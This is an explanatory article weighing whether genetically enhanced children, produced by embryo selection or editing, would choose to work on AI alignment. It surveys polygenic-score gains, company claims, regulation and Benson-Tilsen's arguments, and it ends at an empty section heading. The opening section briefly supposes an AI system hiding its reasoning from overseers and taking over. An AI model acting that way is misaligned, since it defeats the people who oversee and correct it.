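# Whether genetically enhanced children would choose to work on AI alignment

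## The proposal to raise a more intelligent generation to deal with AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI propose using reproductive genetics to raise a generation of unusually intelligent children, hoping that some will grow up to solve problems that today's researchers cannot. The main problem they have in mind is AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Alignment is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour, and cannot yet determine a system's aims from its inner workings. Mother Jones (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, conceding in April 2025 that this makes it hard for developers to rule out dangerous behaviour. A system more capable than its overseers might also hide its reasoning from them. People with these concerns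 worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual work. Many of them describe the danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Reprogenetics is technology that lets parents affect which genes a future child receives. It includes embryo selection (choosing among several embryos by their genetic scores) and embryo editing (changing an embryo's DNA). Enhanced people are those whose genes were selected or edited to increase their expected intelligence. Raising them is one form of human intelligence amplification, which includes any method of making living or future people substantially more intelligent.

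### The "backup plan"

In *How to Make Superbabies*, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman (2025) argue that nobody has said what humanity should do if alignment turns out to be too hard. "Superbabies is a backup plan," they write. They propose to combine favourable genetic variants, now scattered across the population, in one generation and leave that generation to work out how to control a superintelligence. They do not expect the plan to matter in most futures, because they think it more likely than not that AI takes over before the children grow up. But they give a 10–20% chance to a world in which AGI comes late, or a war or an AI disaster delays it, and they think gene editing would be the most important technology of all in that world. They put the plan's cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

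Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, came to a similar view. He spent seven years working on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to solve it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) called amplification "the only way forward for humanity" and set a target of many people seven standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in cognitive ability. One SD is 15 points on an IQ test, and a person seven SDs above the mean would occur naturally about once in a trillion births.

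In late 2024 Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has no tie to the university, to speed up the technology. In a December 2025 funding appeal, the project argued that humanity is short of good ideas because it is short of brainpower. The claim had softened by then, and the project only guessed that intelligence amplification was among the top ways to reduce existential risk from AI. It also cited disease prevention as a reason to fund the work.

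### How embryo selection works

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics already test a few cells from each embryo for extra chromosomes or for single-gene disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease. No single gene determines intelligence, so a company that wants to rank embryos by expected IQ computes a polygenic score. As Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* explains, this score adds up the mostly tiny effects of thousands to millions of genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of many people with their test results or years of schooling.

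Selection exploits chance differences between siblings. Each embryo receives a random half of each parent's genes, so some embryos draw more of the helpful variants than others. An essay by an independent geneticist, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, breaks a child's eventual IQ into three parts: the parents' average genetic value, the embryo's own draw around that average, and everything the score does not capture. The first part is the same for all of a couple's embryos. Nobody can select on the third. That leaves the draw, which carries only half of the variance that the score accounts for in the population. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is then

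$$\text{gain} = 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2} \times k_n$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance in IQ that the score accounts for, and $k_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs. For ten embryos $k_n$ is about 1.54. The essay takes 14% as the ceiling for $R^2$, from a large genetic study of siblings, and that gives 15 × 0.26 × 1.54, or about 6 points. With the 4.9% that the essay credits to published scores, the same formula gives less than 4.

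Selection therefore raises a child's expected score but hardly narrows the spread around it. The best academic polygenic score in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* accounted for 12% of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25, and for up to 15% when tests from several ages were pooled. At 12%, people with the same polygenic score would still differ from one another with an SD of about 14 IQ points, against 15 in the whole population. Much of that remaining variation is also genetic. Twin studies attribute about 66% of the variance at age 17 to genes, far more than any polygenic score can capture. Upbringing, illness and luck account for much of the rest. A couple who implant the top-ranked embryo may well have a child who tests lower than a sibling from a discarded embryo would have.

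### What companies sell in 2026

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF to score up to 20 embryos. In the autumn of 2026 it announced that its newest model could find a 14-point IQ gap between them. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, points out that this is the gap between the worst embryo in the batch and the best. Parents who skip the test can expect an average embryo, so if scores spread evenly around the middle, choosing the best one gains them half the gap, or 7 points. An outside analysis that Komando cites put the gain closer to 5.

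Nucleus has also claimed that selection shifts IQ by 10.8 points. According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that this figure assumes no assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. He called the assumption false for cognitive traits. The assumption matters because similar parents produce genetically similar embryos, which leaves less variation to select from.

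Herasight, a rival that has accused Nucleus of misleading predictions, offers an IQ predictor. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates that using it adds 6 to 9 points. Most independent estimates are lower. A 2019 calculation published in *Cell*, and reported by Mother Jones, found a gain of 2.5 points from choosing among five embryos. Branwen's *Embryo selection* estimated a gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos with the scores available in 2016, and at most 9 with a perfect score of the same type.

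Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Many of the data come from a short test in UK Biobank, a large British health database. GeneSmith and kman believe that its results correlate at only 0.61 when the same people take it twice, against 0.9 for a first-rate IQ test. A noisy test makes a genetic score seem to predict intelligence less well than it does, so correcting for the noise raises the estimated gain. That correction is legitimate, so Herasight's range is not absurd. Still, a gain of about 3 to 6 points over an average sibling seems the safer expectation in 2026 for a couple with five to ten embryos.

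Even this assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of embryo screening for disease, accounts for failed implantation and finds that earlier calculations overstated the benefit. The same must hold for IQ, because a couple whose first-choice embryo fails moves on to their second.

In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change its marketing, which overstated the accuracy of its predictions for IQ and other traits, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. Herasight's own communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, told Mother Jones that an embryo's predicted score viewed in isolation is "borderline nonsense" and that clients should look at serious health risks first.

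### What is only planned

Six IQ points is 0.4 SDs, far short of seven SDs. Selecting from more embryos would not close the gap. GeneSmith and kman estimate a gain of 2 points from two embryos, 6 from ten, 10.5 from a hundred and only 12 from five hundred. The strategy therefore depends on methods that no clinic offers.

One method is embryo editing. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, after altering a gene connected with HIV infection, and went to prison for it. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than older techniques caused. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that the team's leader, Dieter Egli, says the method is not ready for reproductive use. An editor has roughly a day before the embryo's first cell division, and GeneSmith and kman think that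 leaves room for perhaps five changes. That many would have almost no effect on intelligence, because thousands of variants influence it.

To get around this, GeneSmith and kman propose editing stem cells, which can grow and divide in a dish. A laboratory would make some edits, copy the cells, check their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat the process until the cells had hundreds of edits. They estimate that 500 edits would put a child about 50 IQ points above its parents, a projection from statistics. Selection can use a variant that is only near the one causing the effect, but an edit has to change the causal variant itself, so they had to allow for the chance of picking the wrong one. They also advise against pushing the first generation far outside the natural human range, because nobody has data on side effects there.

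The next step is to turn the edited cell into a person, possibly with super-SOX, a modified protein that stem-cell biologist Sergiy Velychko described in 2023. It returns ordinary cells to a state close to that of a very early embryo, and it greatly raised the share of stem-cell-derived mice that survived to adulthood. When GeneSmith and kman wrote, nobody had tried it in monkeys.

Another route is in vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs or sperm from stem cells. It could supply thousands of embryos, or turn an edited cell into an egg. A third route, iterated meiotic selection, would put cells through several rounds of the gene-shuffling that normally happens when the body makes eggs and sperm, and the laboratory would keep the best-scoring cells each time. Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could raise the polygenic score by 10 SDs. A score that accounts for 12% of the variance in IQ has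 a correlation of roughly one third with IQ, so the expected gain in IQ would be about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

Cells carry chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and all of these routes must set those marks in the right pattern for an embryo to develop healthily. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Even Anomaly, who sells embryo selection, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once may be quite a few years away.

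### Money, law and opposition

Some investors in this industry also made fortunes from AI or hold large stakes in it. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, has backed Nucleus. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, invested early in Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell polygenic embryo screening. Altman, his husband and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were among those who put $30 million into Preventive, a startup that studies embryo editing.

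Not all of this money is meant for the backup plan. Preventive says it aims only to prevent disease, although Jennifer Denbow, who researches reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she would not take such companies at their word. Projects closer to the plan have struggled to raise money. Bootstrap Bio, whose founders wrote in 2023 that everyone's life might depend on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians, closed for lack of funds. Velychko needed $4 million for the monkey experiments, and a year after the super-SOX paper GeneSmith had raised about $100,000. The Berkeley Genomics Project relies on donations.

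The law treats embryo selection and embryo editing very differently. American parents may rank their embryos by predicted IQ, and researchers writing in Live Science (2026) called the lack of regulation troubling. Mother Jones lists Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States among the places that prohibit editing an embryo to start a pregnancy. Congress imposes the American ban indirectly, through a clause in its yearly spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application. GeneSmith and kman doubt that the agency has authority over embryo editing, and no court has settled the question. Congress also withholds federal money from research on embryo editing, which leaves private investors to fund it. China issued rules in 2025 that may allow some editing under state supervision. GeneSmith and kman count more than a dozen countries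 with no ban and five with exceptions, including Belgium and Italy. The exceptions mostly concern health, so someone who wanted to edit for intelligence would look for a country that had never legislated on editing.

Medical bodies oppose even the part of the proposal that is legal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that it is being used before the evidence supports it. Scientists are divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). Catholic teaching rejects the practice because choosing one embryo for its traits means freezing or destroying the rest. Some people who worry about AI also criticize the strategy. One reader of *How to Make Superbabies* replied that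 humans have treated creatures they consider less intelligent badly, and that a more intelligent kind of human might do the same.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, asks governments to consider a ban, partly because children may disappoint the people who selected them. One reason they may do so is that they are autonomous. This applies to the backup plan too, since a child chosen for a high score might take up alignment, medicine, or nothing in particular, and nobody could require them to work on alignment. The plan also raises the questions of whether enhanced people would help and whether it is right to create them for that purpose.

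## The case for a plan that lets enhanced people choose their work

Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhanced people will choose their own careers and thinks the plan can still work. He wrote in an online discussion that "we shouldn't be strongly conscripting GE [genetically engineered] children." He expected them to have different interests and did not expect all of them to become great scientists or philosophers. In *New cause area* (2026), he put the idea to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time. When one critic doubted that the children would grow up to work on existential risk, Benson-Tilsen replied that "they can and should do what they want."

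He is counting on a large and varied group in which some people have both the ability and the inclination to help. He thinks humanity's prospects would improve significantly if very many people had an expected ability six SDs above today's average, even if most of them did something else. Ability would not be enough by itself. He also lists curiosity, bravery, determination, independence of mind and wisdom, and in a *FAQ* (2026) he guesses that these are even harder to increase than intelligence. Those traits would have to occur by chance. The number of useful people is therefore the number enhanced multiplied by the share who have all these qualities and want to use them to help. That share can be small if the group is large, but not close to zero.

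Benson-Tilsen also separates his own motive from what he asks of parents, which he calls a "motivational firewall". He works on reprogenetics because of AI, but he wants to offer it to parents as a way to have healthy and capable children, and to defend it on grounds that someone with no interest in AI could accept. Without the firewall, he fears, people could use a supposed benefit to humanity to justify pressuring parents. This version of the plan doesn't require parents to want an alignment researcher, or anyone to tell children that they owe it to the world to become one.

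### The reversal test

People kept asking Benson-Tilsen whether more intelligent people would simply build AGI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he explained why he thought they would do more good than harm (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk). His shortest argument uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to correct for status quo bias, the tendency to favour the way things are just because they are that way.

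The test applies to anything that could be higher or lower. *Reversal test*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either agree that shorter lives would be better or have a strong reason to think the current length is the best. Most possible values are not the best, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to a hypothetical technology for enhancing intelligence and concluded that the consequentialist case for it was very strong.

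Benson-Tilsen argues that more intelligence would probably reduce existential risk, because making many people less intelligent would not reduce it and the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding it. He adds that this is not really a proof.

None of the three lines mentions what enhanced people want. He has to assume that they would divide themselves between dangerous and protective work in a way that leaves the world safer overall. Suppose instead that intelligence helps people who build AI and people who try to make it safe equally. Let $T_A$ be the number of years until alignment research succeeds at today's pace, and $T_C$ the number of years until capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) produces AGI. Alignment wins the race if $T_A < T_C$. If enhanced people multiply the speed of both by $k$, the condition becomes

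$$\frac{T_A}{k} < \frac{T_C}{k}$$

which is true in exactly the same cases as before. Say that alignment needs 60 years and AGI needs 30. Doubling both speeds cuts these to 30 and 15, so AGI still comes first, and it comes 15 years earlier. Uncertainty about the dates makes no difference, since the order stays the same for every pair of dates. To change the winner in this example, enhanced people would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as they speed up capabilities. Benson-Tilsen concedes the point in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects arguments against his own position: an equal speedup would not improve alignment's chances.

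The same arithmetic weakens the first of his three lines of argument. If alignment and AGI research both went half as fast, AGI would take 60 years instead of 30. Alignment still wouldn't be solved in time, but governments would have twice as long to agree on a ban, and Benson-Tilsen himself suggests that regulation may depend less on new ideas than on legwork and on time for people to absorb the danger. Someone who believed in equal speedups could therefore argue, without status quo bias, that a less intelligent population would be safer.

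In part 2, Benson-Tilsen himself offers another answer to the test, which is that institutions that regulate dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are now and might not cope with a rapid change. Bostrom and Ord never claimed that a preference for the status quo is always unjustified, and Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting their challenge and overestimated how widely the test applies. The test also doesn't show how large a change should be. If the safest average were two SDs above today's, the test would correctly favour an increase, but an increase of six SDs could still be a mistake.

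However, the race looks different if governments first restrict capabilities research. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that enhancement cannot work alongside continued AI development. They want to shut down the AI companies and then give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, and sees enhancement as a way to use the time. But he doubts that a ban could cover everything. Regulators can find a data centre full of chips, but they would struggle to find, or even define, a theorist with an ordinary computer. Speculative research would therefore escape a ban, and he expects very intelligent people to accelerate that kind of research most.

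### Why alignment might gain more

To get past the equal case, Benson-Tilsen needs a reason to expect intelligence to favour good outcomes. His main reason is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Most changes to a complicated thing break it. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw power from it. He thinks it is likewise much easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that turns out well for humanity.

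He also argues that people trying to build AGI can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure, because a system that falls short does not kill everyone, but people trying to align it have to succeed with the first system powerful enough to take over. They cannot rely on trial and error, so they need theory and foresight, which he thinks depend especially heavily on intelligence.

This argument assumes more about enhanced people's motives than the reversal test does. It requires some of them to want the good outcome enough to spend years on the theory. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none are doing anything about AI risk. Benson-Tilsen replied that the competence humanity lacks probably requires both high intelligence and other, unknown traits. More IQ would still greatly help people who have those traits. It could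 also make up for missing traits, but only "at a fairly poor rate" and if the right ideas were available.

There is also a gap in the logic. That alignment needs more ideas is a reason to think $T_A$ is long. It does not follow that each additional thinker speeds up alignment more than capabilities. For that, alignment has to depend on insight for a larger share of its work. If a share $s$ of the work in a field depends on insight, and enhanced people do that part $m$ times as fast, the whole field speeds up by

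$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}$$

If $m = 4$, a field that depends on insight for 90% of its work goes about 3.1 times as fast, and one that depends on it for 50% goes 1.6 times as fast. The first gains about 1.9 times as much as the second, which would not quite be enough in the example above, where alignment needed to gain more than twice as much. These figures are invented, but they show that Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on how much more alignment relies on insight than capabilities research does. Large training runs depend heavily on chips and money, so alignment could plausibly gain more than they do. Speculative capabilities research also depends on ideas, so alignment has no obvious advantage over it.

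### Changing what AI developers want

Benson-Tilsen's remaining arguments are about slowing the race to build AGI. People who defend building it often promise cures for disease, longer lives, cheap energy and general prosperity. He argues that if millions of very intelligent people were already producing these things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI and less public justification for it. He also argues that a richer society would have more attention to spare for watching AI developers.

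Under this plan, enhanced people do not need to care about AI. They can become doctors or engineers for the usual reasons. The plan does assume that developers are building AGI for the benefits they advertise. A critic of *New cause area* disagreed, arguing that people are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available much sooner than a generation of geniuses. Benson-Tilsen now concedes much of this. In the *FAQ*, he writes that the effect is "presumably not very large", since many developers probably want money, power or status and would find another excuse. His argument about politics is stronger. Opponents of a global ban say that AI might cure cancer, and a credible alternative would weaken that objection. It might do so even before the children grew up, if the public could see that they were on the way.

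Benson-Tilsen also suspects that some gifted children are drawn to AGI because bullying, stifling schools and a shortage of intellectual peers leave them attached to ambitious projects that they can pursue alone and without permission. A large generation of very intelligent children would have one another as peers, and might prefer doing science together to building a machine that does it. This is his most direct claim about enhanced people's motives, and he has little evidence for it. He says the share of gifted children whose upbringing harms them in this way could be 4% or 40%.

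Benson-Tilsen argues that even enhanced people who went into capabilities research might help, because they would see the danger sooner. He reasons that most leaders of AI companies do not want to die, so a leader who understood that AGI would kill everyone would stop. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it more concrete. For example, people recoil from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive person's arm because they know enough about infection to be afraid, even though they cannot see the virus.

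This requires no motive beyond ordinary self-preservation, but it does assume that AGI is as dangerous as Benson-Tilsen believes and that the danger outweighs whatever a developer stands to gain. A researcher who thinks a rival will build AGI anyway can fully understand the risk and still continue the work.

He calls the last of these arguments "proof by intimidation". A capabilities researcher can currently dismiss warnings from other intelligent people by saying that they know less about AI. That would be harder if a great many people were obviously more able and better informed than the researcher, and almost all of them said that nobody should build AGI. They could say so from any career, but most of them would have to agree and be willing to speak up.

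Prominent scientists have already tried warning people about AI, though on a small scale. According to *The Problem*, the signatories of a public statement on extinction risk from AI included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. Hinton said in 2024 that he put the risk above 50%. Benson-Tilsen observes in part 2 that people have kept going into capabilities research despite many such warnings. Prestige alone has evidently not been enough to stop them, but his argument survives because it relies on near-unanimity among people whom everyone recognises as more able, and three eminent scientists fall far short of that.

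He accepts as valid the objection that many enhanced people may work on capabilities. He answers that if society steers intelligent people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem in its own right, so solving it may also take more intelligence. This is rather circular, because the people who are supposed to fix society's incentives would grow up under them.

### Helping without working on alignment

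Benson-Tilsen has become pessimistic about alignment. In *New cause area* he says he is unsure whether the larger benefit would come from enhanced people solving alignment or finding "some other way to make the world safe". The *FAQ* lists four other ways, which would suit people with quite different interests.

Some enhanced people might go into law, diplomacy or computer security and work out how to enforce a stronger ban on AGI. Nobody knows how to keep such a ban in force for a century, particularly once dangerous research no longer needs a large data centre. Others might improve how societies make decisions, so that a firm consensus forms against taking the risk of building it. Some might work on medicine, energy or housing and remove some of the reasons for wanting AGI. Others might develop better methods of intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen argues that people want an aligned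 AGI because they need more intelligence than they have, so a way to keep increasing human intelligence could substitute for it.

These routes make the plan much less dependent on a single career choice. A generation of excellent doctors and diplomats could be a success, even though it would be a failure if only alignment research counted. But careers can also do harm indirectly. An enhanced chip designer who has never thought about AGI may bring it closer, and so may an investor or a mathematician whose theorem turns out to be useful for training AI. This harm has to be weighed against the indirect help, and Benson-Tilsen does not have an estimate of the balance.

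### The comparison with ordinary children

This case assumes that enhanced people would have roughly normal human values. In a LessWrong discussion of *Fast takeoff in biological intelligence*, one commenter wrote that aligning genetically engineered humans was basically not a problem. Another doubted that genetic changes could raise intelligence without affecting anything else. The first commenter then made a weaker claim, that aligning enhanced children would be only slightly harder than what parents already face with ordinary children. The same commenter noted that Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann seemed to have fairly normal values.

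Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that humans are "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent people share everyone else's basic social motives, and modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions. Benson-Tilsen says that two people typically differ at 5 to 10 million places in their DNA, while the engineering he has in mind would have an effect comparable to changing thousands. The main side effect he knows of is a slight correlation between IQ and autism, of about 0.2, and he says other psychiatric conditions tend to be less common at higher IQs.

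This is reasonable evidence about people within the existing human range, but much weaker evidence about people six or seven SDs above the mean, because none has been observed. The sceptical commenter objected that Einstein and von Neumann are evidence about ordinary humans, not superintelligent ones, and that statistical regularities tend to fail under strong selection. Beren Millidge goes further in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), arguing that highly enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI.

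Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems of trust and incentives to be manageable if the enhanced people start out visibly altruistic, if their intelligence increases slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution. They have in mind a "crack team" that helps humanity through the transition to superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen's plan has no such team. Nobody would select the children for altruism, and most of them would never work in such an institution.

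If enhanced children have values like those of ordinary children, that is reassuring for the plan mainly because ordinary children rarely grow up wanting to destroy the world. They also rarely grow up to work on the problem their parents' generation considered most urgent, so enhanced children probably wouldn't often choose to work on AI alignment.

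## The case that enhanced people's help cannot be counted on

If enhanced people are free to choose their careers, they will probably choose as other able people do, based on interest, pay and what their peers admire. Those motives currently lead many technically gifted people to work on making AI more powerful. Critics of the plan therefore expect enhanced people to work both on alignment and on making AI more powerful, quite possibly with more of them doing the latter.

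Benson-Tilsen gives the most thorough version of this case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he tries to list every reason he can think of why human intelligence amplification might increase existential risk. He warns that many of the points, as he states them, differ from what he believes, but says that some give him "real pause". He also assumes throughout that anyone may use the technology, because he thinks reserving it for people of good character would be impractical and would cause justified conflict. Under that assumption, nobody can screen enhanced people for their motives, so any plan that relies on their help has to work with whatever motives they have.

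### Interest, money and status

A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025) argued that today's geniuses mostly don't work on making AI safe, and that they have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. The commenter expected more geniuses to speed up every kind of research, so that humanity would end up in the same place, "just sooner".

The commenter, who called this 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy, considered ways enhancement might still help and found none convincing. One was that today's AI researchers might be intelligent enough to advance AI but not quite intelligent enough to see why they shouldn't, while enhanced people would see it. But among the people the commenter could observe, raw intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seemed to vary more or less independently. Another was that parents might select for judgement as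 well as IQ. The science for that doesn't exist yet, and the commenter later added that there is no reason to expect parents to favour truth-seeking children who would help with AI risk over ambitious ones who would make it worse.

Benson-Tilsen's list includes a reason why this pattern might last. Society pays people little for benefits that are distant and shared by everyone, such as those from alignment research or from a researcher's decision to stop building AGI. He compares long-term effort to a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters catch the stag only if all of them join in, so anyone who doubts the others does better to chase a hare. A young person who sees a lot of fraud and injustice has less reason to expect cooperation and less hope for the long-term future that alignment would protect. The money and excitement of AGI research then look more attractive. Enhanced children would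 grow up hearing warnings about AI, but they would also know how much AI researchers earn.

Even people who take the warnings seriously may work on something else. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai recalls that a science-fiction novel made him worry about an AI takeover when he was a first-year computer science student. But he took no AI courses. He assumed that plenty of cleverer and harder-working people would eventually work on AI safety, so he went into applied cryptography, hoping to help from the periphery by making networks more secure. A member of a large enhanced generation could easily reason the same way, with better grounds, since many others really would be as able.

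Two readers of that essay added other worries. One, who works on germline engineering (making heritable changes to DNA), imagined creating a few children with IQs above 160. He or she thought three out of four might understand the problem, but the fourth might go to OpenAI or Anthropic to work on capabilities because it is "so much more exciting". The other had interviewed unsuccessfully with AI safety organisations and suspected that the field lacked money more than talent. If so, some enhanced people who wanted to work on alignment might find nobody to pay them.

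These claims rest on impressions and anecdotes. Neither Benson-Tilsen nor these critics count how many gifted people work on capabilities and how many on alignment, or compare their pay. They largely agree on the direction of the imbalance, since Benson-Tilsen also assumes there is far more speculative capabilities research than alignment research. But the size of the imbalance matters too, because it is the baseline for judging how an enhanced generation would divide.

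### Red and Blue research

Benson-Tilsen places capabilities research on a rough spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research is near-term work that uses large training runs to scale up ideas that have shown some promise. Blue research is blue-sky work that looks for new ideas and could escape a ban. He guesses that at any given moment Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

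Added intelligence would speed up Blue research directly, because that research depends heavily on difficult ideas and relatively little on money or permission. The work may also suit very intelligent people's taste for ambitious solitary projects. Progress could also jump suddenly, because a few hard new ideas might let the many small, separate groups now doing Blue research combine their efforts. Alignment researchers might do the same, but there are far fewer of them.

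Red research would gain less directly, since it also needs huge amounts of money and hardware, but it would gain through recruitment. As AI systems become useful in more of the economy, they attract investment, which pays for the salaries and prestige that attract people. Large AI companies could also deliberately recruit enhanced people, which a scattered field of theorists could not do.

Enhancement could do some harm before any enhanced child has chosen a career. An AI company might hurry because it feared that enhanced people would one day replace or stop it, and a government might hurry because a rival state had an enhancement programme and wouldn't share it. While the children are still decades from adulthood, this effect seems small compared with the competition AI companies already face from one another.

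Regulation might benefit least from enhancement, since it may depend more on legwork and time than on new ideas. Most of the politicians and voters would have been born too early to be enhanced, so they would think no faster than people do now. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the contest between researchers and regulators could have a soft threshold, as he thinks tax evasion and media piracy do. Regulators might keep control up to a point, then lose it fairly quickly once the researchers became too capable for them.

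### Why alignment may gain less

The hopeful argument was that alignment research depends more on insight than capabilities research does, and so should benefit more from intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that the alignment field may make poor use of the intelligence it gets.

Capabilities researchers can run many experiments and quickly see what works. They have partly working systems to refine, and they can borrow from neighbouring fields such as hardware and neuroscience, which enhanced people would also speed up. Their ideas combine easily. A new training method, for example, may work with many existing model designs and datasets. Many people can therefore work on different projects in parallel. In alignment, Benson-Tilsen says, the most important problems mostly appear only in AGI itself, which nobody can yet study. Progress often consists of learning why some class of solutions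 fails, and these lessons don't combine in the same way.

He compares this to P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of proof strategies cannot settle it. Someone who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years on a strategy that cannot work, so adding newcomers helps less than it would in a field where any approach might work. Benson-Tilsen is unsure how well the comparison holds.

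Alignment may also need more of the traits that IQ tests don't measure. His examples include patience, humility about one's own ideas, and a willingness to drop an interesting or lucrative line of work that doesn't help. If those traits are the limit, extra intelligence does less. The earlier illustration assumed that enhanced people would do the insight-dependent part of the work four times as fast in both fields, which sped up alignment 3.1 times and capabilities 1.6 times. Suppose that a shortage of patience and judgement cuts the fourfold advantage to 1.5 in alignment only. The alignment speedup becomes

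$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1.5} \approx 1.4$$

and capabilities now gains more, even though alignment still depends more on insight. With these invented figures, that happens whenever the advantage in alignment is below about 1.7.

A team that wanted to use an aligned AI to end the danger would also be at a disadvantage to a reckless team. Its AI would have to be powerful enough to end the danger, so the team would need major advances in capabilities as well as in alignment, while a reckless team would need only the advances in capabilities.

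How much this matters depends on whether researchers can learn about AGI from experiments on today's models. Benson-Tilsen thinks they can learn little. If he is wrong, a large part of alignment research is experimental work that people can do in parallel and see results from, much as in capabilities research, and the two fields differ less. If he is right, alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also benefits from somewhat intelligent ones. In that case, the embryo selection on sale in 2026, which adds a few IQ points, would mostly produce people more able to help with capabilities research than with alignment.

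A broader worry is that technology would make people more capable without making them wiser, because wisdom is harder to measure than IQ. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control.

### The first families to enhance

Even with open access, some parents may use the technology before others. There are reasons to be cautious about it, and the first parents to use it may be unusually willing to ignore them. Benson-Tilsen suggests that these parents might be overconfident, hostile to regulation or very optimistic about technology, and that their children might be drawn to reckless technology for the same reasons. Some might want to enlist their children in an ideology or a cause. Similarly, a government that allowed enhancement despite international pressure might also ignore limits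 on AI, and one that forced enhancement on its citizens might force the children into AGI research.

He has no data on such parents and offers these traits only as possibilities. The industry's investors fit the description to some extent, since some of them also build AI or have large stakes in it. But they are not the parents, and the people who have argued hardest for this technology as a response to AI are afraid of AGI. Parents who want to enlist a child in a cause could include people whose cause is AI safety. The selection effect could therefore push the first enhanced children toward alignment work or away from it, depending on who the parents are and how much of their outlook the children adopt. The effect should also weaken as more ordinary families use the technology.

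How other people treat the children could matter more. If enhancement is controversial, enhanced people may face persecution, and Benson-Tilsen fears that some would become selfish, nihilistic or reckless. Isolation could have a similar effect, even without open hostility. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he suggests that very intelligent children may take rules more seriously than others do, notice that adults only pretend to follow them, and lose faith that society is good. Some might then look for a way to upend the world on their own, such as AGI.

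Society would also have less experience in dealing with enhanced people. Parents and teachers might not know how to pass on values to someone much more intelligent than they are, and might not notice when that person was lying or mistaken. Always being the cleverest person present could also make someone overconfident about handling AI and less willing to take advice.

Benson-Tilsen hoped that having one another as peers would make enhanced people less drawn to AGI, but he also warns that a close-knit first cohort might share its mistakes, check one another's ideas less and end up concentrated in AGI research, especially if AI companies recruited among them. A group of gifted twenty-year-old friends could plausibly all join a laboratory or all avoid it, which makes the outcome harder to predict than their average preference would suggest.

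### The very intelligent people who already exist

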